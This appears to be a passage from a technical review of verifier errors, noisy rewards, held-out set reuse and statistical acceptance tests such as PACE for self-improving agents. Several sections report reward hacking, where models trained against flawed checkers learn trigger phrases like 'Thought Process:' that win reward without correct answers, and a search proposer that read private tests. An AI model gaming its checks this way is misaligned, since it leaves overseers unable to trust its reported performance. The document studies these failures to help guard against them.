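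Model judges don't meet the independence condition, because they tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call to a random judge with a majority vote over nine calls raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio t/f fell slightly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, majority voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate at 64 samples by 4.8 points. Developers therefore have to measure whether voting helps on their own task before adding more judge calls.

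### Training on noisy rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a group of answers to each problem and the verifier gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 or 0. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A single verdict changes the weights only slightly, so the effect of training depends on the average rewards that correct and wrong answers receive.

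Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a simple model. Let p be the share of wrong answers the model gives to a problem. Then

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate, σ measures the spread of the rewards, and J = t − f. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero the model drifts, and below zero wrong answers take over. As long as J is positive, noise mainly slows training down, by a factor of roughly 1/J.

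The verifier with the 40% false-accept rate has a J of 0.4. Using it as a gate made the loop lose 20 points, but training with it as the source of rewards should still work, about two and a half times more slowly than with a perfect verifier. The gate judges each change only once and its mistakes stay in the system, whereas training averages over many answers, and correct ones earn the reward twice as often as wrong ones. This holds only if the verifier's errors are random.

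Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python code while corrupting its rewards at controlled rates. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theory predicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the scores at J = 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. False accepts therefore did more damage at the same J. Because the training budget was fixed, slower learning meant a lower final score.

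Training can correct for a verifier's errors if their rates are known. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace each reward r with (r − f) / (t − f), where t is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. With t at 80% and f at 40%, an accepted answer gets 1.5 and a rejected one gets −1. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The corrected rewards become large and erratic when t and f are close, so Cai and colleagues also derived a correction that needs only the false-reject rate. A system can estimate that rate by sending some of the rejected answers to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that this version raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false rejects were artificial and depended on an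 answer's format. With real verifiers, it added only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how much noise training can tolerate without any correction in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and inverted every test result in a random share of the groups of answers. They then measured the model on 90 other problems with the correct tests, using three to six training runs per setting. The average score was 0.890 with clean rewards. It stayed within 0.01 of that at noise rates up to 20% and within about 0.02 at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. The small differences at noise rates up to 30% are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

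Part of this tolerance is due to the kind of noise. Inverting a whole group reverses one training update but keeps the contrast between correct and wrong answers, so at 20% noise the average update still points the right way, with 60% of its normal strength. When Plesner and colleagues instead inverted the results of individual answers at a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups at the same rate. They also redrew the errors each time a problem came up, whereas a faulty test suite gives the same wrong verdict every time. When language models predicted the test results, which is closer to how real judges err, a judge with 30 billion parameters led to a best score of 0.871 and one with 4 billion to 0.704, each in a single run.

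Other results seem to contradict each other. In a study by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were inverted for 40% of the questions, not far below its 75.9% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they were inverted for 30%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that training is robust to noise at all. In that study the wrong reference answers were mistakes the model had made, so the verifier rewarded errors that the model was already inclined to repeat. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered the average score on five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were, and the correction based on the false-reject rate failed even with the true noise rates. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two sides were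 studying different kinds of noise, which fits the evidence.

Claims of tolerance also need caution because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a model use one from the Qwen family. One of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, against 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A Qwen model's good score on MATH-500 after noisy training is therefore weak evidence that the noise did no harm. This doubt applies less to Plesner and colleagues' result because they used coding tasks and found a similar pattern at low noise rates in GLM4 9B, a model from another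 family.

Systematic false rejects can distort training as well as slow it. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. In another study, correcting the false rejects made by an ordinary rule-based maths checker raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

### Why stronger optimisation makes a fixed verifier worse

A verifier's error rate is an average over a particular set of outputs, and optimisation changes that set. Suppose a verifier accepts any answer containing a certain word, and the model uses that word in 1% of its wrong answers. If the verifier makes no other mistakes, its measured false-accept rate is 1% and its J is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Training then makes the word more common, because answers containing it are always rewarded, while other answers are rewarded only when correct. Once every wrong answer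 contains the word, the false-accept rate is 100%, even though the verifier's rules haven't changed.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments of this kind on arithmetic tasks, and Gupta and Joshi give the figures. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy got stuck at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this damage because it brought too little extra reward. The harm depended on how much extra reward a trigger brought and how often the model used it at the start. The overall error rate and J measure neither of these, so both predicted the outcome poorly. The triggers were artificial, but real judges have similar weaknesses. In another study in the review, a model was trained against a judge that tended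 to accept stock openings, and 94% of its outputs ended up being just the phrase "Thought Process:".

Researchers knew about the general problem long before developers trained language models on automatic checks. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues showed that a few wrongly rewarded states can produce a nearly worst-case outcome. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that optimising too hard against a reward model can lower true performance. Many developers then adopted rule-based rewards, partly because they expected these rewards to be hard to game.

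Newer work finds the same separation between measured and true reward with both learned and rule-based verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe one run with a fine-tuned judge in which measured and true reward diverged after about 450 training steps, and another with a deterministic logic checker in which they diverged after about 250. In training on medical answers graded against a list of criteria, the share of criteria that a weak judge got wrong, among those it newly marked as met, rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Most of this evidence comes from maths and from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the review found no training studies of verifiers for agents.

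This deterioration isn't inevitable. In one study, incomplete tests for short Python problems accepted some wrong programs and inflated the training reward, but these false accepts did not become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on separate problems was unaffected. This is probably because exploiting a missing test case in one problem doesn't help the model with the next. Gupta and Joshi conclude that what matters is whether the model can find a verifier error and reproduce it.

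A verifier can also get worse because the system's mistakes become more plausible. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that false accepts are more common among the passing solutions of weaker models, because a strong model produces few wrong solutions in the first place. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct solution. With Iyengar's false-accept rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing solutions are wrong, compared with only about 3% of the strong model's. Still, as a self-improving system gets better, a false-accept rate measured at the start becomes too optimistic.

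Resetting the pass threshold can partly correct wrong verdicts from verifiers that return a score. Iyengar compared two Llama models of different sizes and found that, with 16 of 19 reward models, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than the smaller model's. After he reset each threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would produce. A test suite that returns only pass or fail has no threshold to reset, so it needs new tests.

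Selecting the highest-scoring candidate is another form of optimisation. As the number of samples grows, the winner comes from the very top of the score range, so success depends on the verifier's accuracy there rather than its average accuracy. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and reward models. Picking the top scorer gave 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% from picking randomly among the answers that judges accepted. On GPQA it gave only about 43%, lower than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. Luck also inflates top scores, but a retest would reveal that. A wrong answer with features the verifier overrates will score highly every time.

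A trustworthy verifier helps, but training may have to use it often. In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to delay a run that would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing a collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the system's own outputs at the start and end of training. A loop that keeps or discards changes needs the same precaution. In the example at the start of this section, the loop with the 5% false-accept rate would stop gaining once the search had pushed that rate to 18%, even if its proposals were no worse than before.

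## Held-out sets and what happens when they are reused

Even an error-free verifier's scores can be misleading when a loop reuses the same tasks. The best of many scores is partly luck, and once the loop uses its scores to write new candidates, the candidates start to fit those particular tasks.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a loop produces 50 candidates, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each one on 100 tasks. Each score then has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 50 scores will be on average 2.25 standard errors above the true rate, or about 61%. The candidate with that score is still expected to solve only 50% of new tasks.

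The same calculation gives these expected top scores for other numbers of candidates and tasks, again with a true rate of 50%:

| Candidates | 100 tasks | 400 tasks | 1,600 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| 50 | 61% | 56% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 58% | 54% |

Four times as many tasks halve the excess, while a hundred times as many candidates only about double it.

Real candidates differ in quality, so the top scorer is usually both better and luckier than the rest. If true success rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and testing on 100 tasks adds random error with the same standard deviation, the best score among 50 candidates will be about 66%, and the candidate that earned it will have a true success rate of about 58%. Selecting that candidate is still correct because it has the highest expected success rate, but reporting a gain of 16 points would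 overstate the true gain of 8.

### When scores shape the next proposal

These figures assume that the candidates exist before anyone looks at a score. In that case a standard bound applies, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use as their starting point. For k candidates and n tasks, the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × e^(−2ε²n).

With 1,000 tasks and 100 candidates, all the scores are within 6.4 points of the truth with 95% probability. With 10,000 candidates, the margin is 8.0 points. The margin grows with √(log k / n), where k is the number of candidates and n is the number of tasks, so testing many more candidates widens it only slightly.

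A self-improving system breaks the assumption, because its proposer uses earlier candidates' scores to write the next one. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and it can make the error much larger. For example, a program with no knowledge of a subject submits 100 random answer sheets to a test of 1,000 yes/no questions and receives the score of each. It reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then answers each question by majority vote of the sheets. Each sheet is now right on only about 51.3% of the questions, but the small advantages add up to a combined score of about 60%. The best single random sheet would score about 54%. With 400 sheets, the combined score rises to about 69%, while the best single sheet reaches only 55%. With adaptive reuse, the error grows roughly with √(k / n).

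Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, found the same effect in a procedure many people would consider careful. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept only the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier and tested it on the same held-out examples. It scored over 63%, although no classifier can be expected to beat 50% on random labels. A self-improvement loop follows the same procedure if it uses a held-out set to confirm each change and then reports its final score on that set.

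### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both of the main remedies limit how much the proposer can learn about the held-out set. Dwork and colleagues called their algorithm Thresholdout. The analyst may use the training set freely, but can consult the held-out set only through the algorithm:

1. The algorithm starts with a threshold T and a budget of B corrections.
2. For each question, such as the accuracy of a classifier, it computes the answer on the training set and on the held-out set.
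3. If the two differ by less than T plus some random noise, it returns the training answer.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with noise added and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In step 3, the analyst learns only that the training result held up. The noise keeps any single held-out example from having much influence on a reply, a property known as differential privacy. Questions whose training answers hold up therefore reveal little about the held-out set, and the number of them that the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than n². In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented overfitting to the held-out set, but the accuracy it reported was off by up to 4 points. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst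 still found a good classifier.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning competitions, where a public leaderboard shows each team's best result. It works with a loss, such as the share of wrong answers, so lower is better:

1. Choose a step size η and set the best loss so far to infinity.
2. Compute the new submission's loss on the held-out set.
3. If it beats the best loss by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and record it as the new best.
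4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

A submission that is slightly better by chance gets no feedback. The proof relies on the limited number of possible sequences of replies. Loss lies between 0 and 1, so the best loss can improve only about 1/η times. A given proposer's next candidate depends only on the replies so far, so one could in principle list every candidate it might submit. Blum and Hardt apply the bound for fixed candidates to that list. The error in the best score then grows at most with (log k / n)^(1/3), instead of with √k as on a leaderboard that publishes every score. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions. The Ladder avoids this limit because it does not give accurate scores for submissions that did not improve.

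These guarantees are far too weak for agent benchmarks. Blum and Hardt's formula requires hundreds of thousands of examples to keep the error of the best score within 5 points over 100 submissions, and agent benchmarks usually have a few hundred tasks. The Thresholdout experiment also used less noise than the method's proof requires. A developer can still use the idea by telling the proposer only whether a candidate passed, and withholding the score and the record of what went wrong.

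*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when a participant has several accounts, the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A system that runs parallel searches and pools their results is in a similar position. Dwork and colleagues began this line of research with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). According to Blum and Hardt, one of that paper's methods has an error that grows with √(r × log k / n), where r is the number of rounds of feedback. A loop that writes candidates in four batches of 25, with no scores until each batch is complete, tests 100 candidates with an r of about 4. Larger batches should therefore make a held-out set last longer, though the loop has less feedback to use when writing each batch.

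### Why people may overfit less than the theory allows

The worst case requires a proposer that exploits its feedback as efficiently as the program with the random answer sheets, and people seem to be less efficient. Blum and Hardt obtained the real submissions to a photo-quality competition on the contest site Kaggle and found little overfitting. Errors on the public leaderboard were generally within the range expected from chance, and the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's. But this was one competition, and they also mention many forum posts by Kaggle users whose public scores turned out to be inflated.

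A language model that improves an agent may show similar restraint, because it usually proposes general changes, such as a better file editor, which can't easily encode the answers to particular tasks. The number of candidates is also often modest, with 80 in each run of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

But the conditions on Kaggle were more favourable. Competitors received one number per submission, and Kaggle limited both its precision and how often they could submit. An automated proposer often reads full logs of failed attempts, which reveal far more about the tasks than a score does. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the proposer even saw the private tests. Agent test sets are also small because each task is expensive to run, and an automated loop can keep reusing them for as long as someone pays for it. The Kaggle result is therefore reassuring about a proposer that sees only occasional scores,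 but much less so about one that reads the logs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides one of the clearer measurements of how much a search score overstates a gain. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran it a second time on Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 programming exercises in six languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the exercises. During the search, agents attempted at most a small random subset. On the subset's 50 main tasks, the score rose from 14.0% for the starting agent to 38.0% for the best one. On the full benchmark, the same two agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points, or about two-thirds of the 24 points measured on the subset.

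The full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks, so even 30.7% is probably a little high as a measure of the best agent's performance on unseen tasks. If the agent repeated its 19 successes on the search tasks, it solved about 50 of the other 175, or 29%. The starting agent solved about 14% of those 175.

Selection could explain the whole 7.3-point gap between 38.0% and 30.7%. An agent with a true rate of 30.7% has a standard error of 6.5 points on 50 tasks, so the best of just five equally good agents would on average score 7.6 points too high. The starting agent scored almost the same on both sets, so the subset was not noticeably easier for that agent. But the proposer read records of failures on these tasks, so some of its changes may have suited them in particular. Running the best agent on the same 50 tasks again would show how much of the excess came from lucky attempts. The rest would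 come from the agent's fit to those tasks, either because selection favored agents that happened to suit them or because the proposer made changes that did.

Three runs of the search on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the search works reliably. But if each run reports its best score on the search tasks, averaging the runs does not remove the selection bias.

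The transfer tests avoid this bias by running each agent on the benchmark from the other search:

| Agent | Tested on | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved on SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that evolved on Polyglot, so most of the Polyglot gain cannot come from fitting Polyglot's tasks. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench. That is about one standard error if the two scores come from separate attempts at 200 tasks, so the gain could be chance.

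Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the evolved agents with other models. The SWE-bench agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. The search had used these same tasks, so the result shows that the gain does not depend on one model but is weak evidence about new tasks. The Polyglot agent barely helped other models. On the full benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. The paper cites these gains of about one point as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but they are too small to support that. It seems more likely that the search mostly fixed difficulties that o3-mini had with the original tools.

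### Selecting on held-out tasks

*Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) criticizes developers of self-improving coding agents for typically reporting the highest pass rate over many rounds, usually on a single set of tasks with nothing held out. Readers cannot tell from that number whether the agent improved or got lucky. The usual remedy is to accept a change only if it passes on tasks that the proposer has not seen.

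*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) applied such a gate to an agent that answers questions about long chat histories, using the 500-question benchmark LongMemEval-S. The loop classifies the agent's failures, picks the most common kind that it can address, and has a language model write a repair. The repair must first pass a code check and a trial run in isolation. It must then reduce the targeted kind of failure on the development questions without lowering overall accuracy there. If it does, the loop runs it on a confirmation set and keeps it if accuracy on that set does not fall.

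Nakajima repeated the experiment with five random splits of the questions. Held-out accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points in four of them and by 1 point in the fifth. The gate rejected nearly all the repairs that changed how the agent ranked retrieved messages, and the repairs that worked were edits to the prompt. In one run, accuracy rose by 18 points on the development questions but only 4 on the held-out ones, so a loop without the gate would have reported the larger gain.

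The gate's threshold was weak because a repair passed if its measured change on the confirmation set was zero or better, and a repair with no effect has at least an even chance of passing. Nakajima blames this threshold for the fifth division, where the loop kept changes that were within the noise, and recommends a stricter one. The loop also used the confirmation set to decide which repairs to keep, so it is not an audit set, and gains measured on it are somewhat inflated. Only two of the five results were statistically significant, one of them before any correction for the four successive promotions in that run. The five results are not independent confirmations, because all the divisions draw on the same 500 questions.

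Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026) also kept a separate test set in *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting*. Their agent writes scripts for electronic design automation (EDA), which is software for designing chips. The model stays fixed, and the system turns records of past tasks into notes and skills for later ones. They divided 158 tasks into 98 for training, 20 for validation and 40 for testing, and put more of the harder tasks in the test set. After each round, the system kept its new notes unless the validation score had fallen by more than 5 points since the previous round. Each score below is the mean of five runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

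| Agent's notes | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 66.0% ± 7.2 |
| After round 1 | 81.0% ± 8.2 | 78.0% ± 9.9 |
| After round 2 | 88.0% ± 2.7 | 80.0% ± 3.1 |
| After round 3 (rejected) | 80.0% ± 3.5 | 75.5% ± 6.7 |
| Written by an engineer | not reported | 77.5% ± 5.3 |

The rise from 66.0% to 80.0% is about four times its standard error, counting only the variation between runs, so the notes very probably helped on these tasks. The lead of 2.5 points over the engineer's notes equals one task out of 40 and is smaller than its standard error. Liu and colleagues also conclude that the fall on the test set in round 3 confirms that the gate had caught real overfitting. A fall is consistent with overfitting, but this one is only about 1.4 standard errors.

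Another weakness of their rule is that it compares each round with the one before, so a system could lose 4 points in every round and never trigger it. Comparing with the best earlier version would prevent this slow decline, although the best earlier score is likely to be too high. With 20 validation tasks, a single task is worth 5 points, so chance would often trigger a tighter limit.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* has the cleanest of these designs. Its loop chooses the final harness using only training tasks, then scores it once on a sealed test set. On BrowseComp+, two changes found by the loop raised the sealed score from 16.9% to 30.8%. One recovers when the model runs out of tokens while reasoning, and the other makes the model check its answer before finishing. Across seven domains, the gains that the system credited ranged from 9 to 15.5 points,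 or 86% to 147% of the gains in training. The equivalent share is 69% for the Darwin Gödel Machine on the full Polyglot benchmark and 22% for the run in which Nakajima's 18-point gain shrank to 4. The 86% to 147% range covers only gains that passed a significance test, so it probably leans high. A share above 100% is more likely to reflect chance or an easier test set than an agent that improves more on unfamiliar tasks.

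The same paper cites a study of AIRA₂, another system, and that study argues that some reported overfitting is evaluation noise. This is plausible for Polyglot. Either way, the search score is too high, but repeated runs reduce noise, while only new tasks can reveal overfitting.

### Dividing the tasks and sizing each set

A self-improvement loop needs a development set, a selection set and an audit set. The selection set contains held-out tasks used to decide which candidates to keep, and the proposer should receive as little information from it as possible. If developers look at the audit result, change the loop and run it again, the audit set has become another selection set.

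The audit set should be large enough to detect the smallest gain that would matter. Running both versions on the same tasks helps a great deal, because tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. If d is the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results, and δ is the true gain, the required number of tasks is about

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gain. The figures in the table are for an incumbent that solves 50% of tasks and, in the paired comparison, a d of 20%.

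| True gain | Separate tasks for each version | Same tasks for both |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,350 each | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 1,560 each | 620 |
| 10 points | 385 each | 150 |

On the same assumptions, a set of 200 tasks can reliably detect a gain of about 9 points, and a set of 60 can detect a gain of about 15. Most single edits to an agent probably produce smaller gains, so a loop that tests them one at a time on 60 tasks often accepts or rejects them by chance. Running each task several times reduces the noise from the model's randomness, but it cannot make up for a set with too few kinds of task.

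Sizing the selection set is harder because developers use it to compare many candidates. The bound for fixed candidates requires about 1,520 tasks for 50 candidates and 1,980 for 500 to give a 95% probability that every score is within 5 points of its true value. More tasks may be needed if earlier results influence which candidates are proposed. Using fresh tasks in each round is safe but requires many tasks. Splitting 600 tasks across four rounds, for example, leaves 150 per round, enough to detect a gain of 10 points but not one of 5. Sequential tests on paired results can use tasks more efficiently. Developers may also want to reserve some held-out tasks for catching regressions.

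When tasks are scarce, how they are divided should depend on the goal. A developer who only wants a better agent can use nearly all of them for development and selection, but anyone who wants to publish the size of the gain needs a proper audit set, even if the resulting agent is slightly worse.

### How tasks leak between sets

Sets can share information even when no task appears in two of them, because many benchmarks contain closely related tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot subset includes an exercise called "wordy" in Rust, Java, JavaScript and Python, and the full benchmark repeats other exercises across languages too. The 175 exercises outside the subset are therefore not entirely new. This probably mattered little for a system that edits general tools, but could matter a lot for one that remembers solutions. Random division does not solve the problem, so developers need to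 keep all versions of an exercise, or all issues from one software project, in the same set.

An agent's memory can also carry answers from training tasks into evaluation. Liu and colleagues found that an agent could copy the stored solution of a similar training task instead of learning a method. To reduce this, their system stores only the names of the functions a solution used, without their order or parameters, and removes details that identify the task. When they restored the full sequences, the validation score fell from 88.0% to 83.3%. With 20 tasks, this difference is uncertain, but there is no sign that the protection reduced accuracy.

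Task selection can also bias an audit. Suppose a developer builds the audit set from tasks the incumbent failed, to make it challenging. Some of those failures were bad luck, so an identical copy of the incumbent would solve a few of the tasks and appear to have improved. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing the tasks before seeing any results, or by rerunning the incumbent alongside the candidate.

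## Statistical tests for accepting a change

The simplest acceptance rule is to run the candidate on a small set of tasks and keep it if it scores higher than the incumbent. According to *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), nearly all self-improving agents use this rule when they run unattended. The rule accepts many useless changes. If a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and the two get different results on 10 of 40 tasks, the candidate has a 38% chance of scoring higher, so a loop that tries 50 such candidates will keep about 19. A statistical test can reduce that number, but it also misses some real improvements and often needs more evaluations.

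### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Testing both versions on the same tasks removes part of the noise, because neither gets an easier set. Suppose the incumbent solves 20 of 40 tasks and the candidate solves 24, a gain of 10 percentage points. If each version had its own random draw of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points. If both had the same tasks and their results differed on 10 of them, it would be about 8 points. Using the same tasks doesn't remove the randomness of the model itself, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

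Pairing also shows how many wins and losses make up a gain. A task is a win if only the candidate solves it, a loss if only the incumbent does, and a tie otherwise. The lead of four tasks could come from 4 wins and no losses, 7 wins and 3 losses, or 12 wins and 8 losses. The common rule treats these records alike, although they are not equally good evidence that the candidate is better.

McNemar's test, published in 1947, ignores ties and treats the other tasks as coin tosses. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each of these tasks is at most as likely to be a win as a loss. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that a fair coin would produce at least the observed number of wins. This probability is 6% for 4 wins and no losses, 17% for 7 wins and 3 losses, and 25% for 12 wins and 8 losses, so all three candidates fail at the usual limit of 5%. Five wins and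 no losses would pass, at 3%.

The 5% limit holds only if the loop applies the test once, after a number of tasks fixed in advance. When tasks are expensive, a developer would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But a loop that repeats the test after every task that isn't a tie, and accepts the candidate the first time the result falls below 5%, will accept about 10% of useless changes within the first 20 such tasks, and more if testing continues.

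### How PACE accumulates evidence

PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation) replaces this test with one that a loop can check after every task. It works like a series of bets on the candidate:

1. Set the evidence E to 1.
2. Run both versions on a task, and skip it if the result is a tie.
3. Multiply E by 1 + λ for a win and by 1 − λ for a loss. The number λ is the fraction of the current evidence that the test bets on a win.
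4. Accept the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false accept.
5. If the tasks run out first, keep the incumbent.

ZayxShawn uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so a win multiplies the evidence by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the threshold is 20. Eight wins without a loss are enough, because they bring the evidence to 25.6, while seven bring it to only 17.1. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins. Six wins and four losses leave the evidence at 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 0.71, which is below the starting value of 1. The common rule would keep that candidate because it is two tasks ahead.

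The guarantee holds under early stopping because the bets are fair or worse when the candidate is no better than the incumbent. With even odds, the next task multiplies the evidence by 1.5 or 0.5, which is 1 on average. No stopping rule can raise the average final value above 1, just as no gambler can beat a fair game by choosing when to leave. If the evidence reached 20 for 6% of these candidates, stopping at 20 would give an average of at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, which is impossible. So at most 5% can ever reach 20, however often the loop checks. This result is called Ville's inequality.

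### What happened when agents used PACE

ZayxShawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models stayed fixed, and another language model proposed one edit to their prompt per round. In the main experiments, the agents solved school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The loop used the same 40 development tasks in every round. A separate set of 120 audit tasks measured the effect of each accepted change, which counted as false if it did not raise accuracy on those tasks.

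In the controlled runs, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large improvement that a good rule should keep. ZayxShawn left out the smallest model because it could not do the task even without that instruction. The table gives averages and standard deviations across five runs.

| Model | Rule | Changes accepted per run | False accepts | Gain on audit tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
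| 1.5B | Common rule | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points ± 3 |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points ± 4 |
| 3B | Common rule | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points ± 30 |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points ± 4 |

PACE kept the one real improvement in every run and nothing else. With the smaller model, the changes that the common rule wrongly accepted did no lasting damage. With the larger model, some runs under that rule lost a lot of accuracy, although ZayxShawn points out that five runs are too few to establish the 20-point difference in the averages. A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE on both models, so these results support paired testing in general, not betting specifically.

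The second experiment had no planted improvement. The agents sampled their answers at random, as deployed agents usually do, so the development scores fluctuated from one attempt to the next. Over three runs per model, the common rule accepted between 13 and 21 changes per run, and the audit marked 72% to 100% of them as false. PACE accepted about one change in three runs with each of the two smaller models and none with the largest. The audit is noisy, so the percentages are approximate, but the numbers of accepted changes don't depend on it.

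The false accepts did less harm than one might expect. Average accuracy fell by 4.9 points (standard deviation 3.0) for the smallest model and by 3.1 points (standard deviation 7.0) for the 1.5B model. It did not fall for the 3B model, although all of that model's accepted changes were classed as false in the audit. Most of these edits apparently made no difference, so the main problem for the larger models was an unstable prompt.

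Two further benchmarks, SVAMP (more school maths) and ARC-Challenge (science questions), gave similar results. ZayxShawn also varied α from 0.01 to 0.10 and the number of development tasks from 20 to 80, and PACE found the planted improvement every time. This is weak evidence of its sensitivity, because a 57-point improvement is easy to find. When a milder instruction left only 18 points to gain, PACE gained 14 of them on average. The common rule gained all 18, but 17% of the changes it accepted were harmful.

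PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations than the common rule in the controlled runs, for example 1,712 instead of 2,080 with the 1.5B model. The published algorithm stops early only when it accepts a candidate. This happened once per run, so it can account for only a small part of the reduction. The rest may come from abandoning candidates that could no longer reach the threshold, but the paper does not describe such a step.

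All of this evidence comes from prompt edits to small models from one family, with one proposer and a loop that ZayxShawn built for the purpose. PACE needs only the paired results, so developers could attach it to a system that edits code or tools, but ZayxShawn did not test this.

### What the 5% limit covers

PACE limits the false-accept rate f from the earlier formula, which is the share of useless candidates that it accepts. A developer can't conclude from this limit that 95% of accepted changes are real improvements, because that share also depends on how many of the proposals are good.

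The 5% limit on false accepts applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 50 useless candidates could accept 2.5 of them on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false accept could be as high as 92%. ZayxShawn tried a method that controls errors over a series of tests, but at α = 0.01 it was so strict that it rejected the planted 57-point improvement.

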